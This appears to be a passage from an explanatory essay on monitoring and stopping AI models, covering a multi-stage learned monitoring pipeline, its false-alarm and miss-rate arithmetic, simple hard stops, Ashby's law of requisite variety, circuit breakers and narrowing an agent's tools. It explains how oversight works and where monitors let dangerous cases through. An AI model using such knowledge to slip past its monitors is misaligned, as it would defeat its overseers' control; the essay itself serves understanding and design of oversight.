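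Companies therefore use other neural networks, which can recognise a request in new wording because they were trained on many examples. They usually call these networks monitors too, although they are learned. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system with several stages. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. These check the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of problems such as data theft or unauthorised access. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

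The stages are necessary because harmful tokens are rare. If the small detectors wrongly flagged one token in 100,000, they would raise a million false alarms a day on those 100 billion tokens. If a second stage wrongly upheld one in 1,000 of these alarms, 1,000 would remain. If a third wrongly upheld one in 100 of those, ten a day would remain, which a team can handle.

Real dangers also have to pass all three stages, so some are lost. If each stage independently recognises 90% of dangerous cases, only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, reach the team. Fewer are lost if the stages tend to miss the same cases, but then they probably also raise the same false alarms, and more than ten a day will reach the team.

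At the end of such a chain, the software may well compare a single score with a threshold, say 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. This comparison is as simple as the brown-out detector's, but the score comes from a network that nobody can fully check rather than from two resistors. A sensible design therefore keeps the learned part out of the stop itself. Control Room refuses requests using a yes-or-no check that engineers can test thoroughly, and a person can order the halt even if the detectors have flagged nothing.

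### Does a regulator need as much variety as the model?

There is a theoretical objection to simple stops. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that only variety can destroy variety, a principle he called the law of requisite variety. If a system can suffer D different disturbances and its regulator has R different responses, then

number of different outcomes ≥ D / R

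A regulator with three responses to 12 disturbances cannot reduce the outcomes to fewer than four. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^5000 different texts of 1,000 tokens each. A stop has only two responses, on and off, so it can at best halve that number, which makes no practical difference. On this view, only a regulator about as complex as the model could keep the model's effects within acceptable limits.

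But the law holds only when, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Cutting the power breaks this condition because all 10^5000 texts then lead to the same outcome, which is no text. A spending limit works similarly. An agent with $50 can buy millions of different things, but it cannot spend more than $50 on any of them. A crude stop therefore needs to bound only a few quantities and can ignore everything else the model does.

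US stock exchanges already halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, unless the fall comes late in the day. The rule applies whether the cause is a war, a typing error or a badly designed trading program. Barnett and colleagues recommend similar circuit breakers for markets, power grids and supply chains in which AI systems could set off cascading failures. Circuit breakers protect the grid or the market without anyone having to understand the model.

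The reply is convincing for harm that grows with something countable, such as money, computing time or messages sent. It fails for harm that a few sentences can cause, because any limit low enough to block those sentences would also block nearly all useful answers. Stopping only the harmful texts requires a detector that can tell them apart from the rest, and Ashby's objection applies fully to that detector.

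Engineers can also satisfy the law by reducing what the model can do. An agent whose only tool sets a thermostat between 16 and 24 degrees has few ways to cause harm, whatever text it produces, and a range check of a few lines of code covers them. A chatbot that answers questions from the public would lose most of its use if it were restricted that much, so its makers have to rely on learned detectors and accept the detectors' errors.
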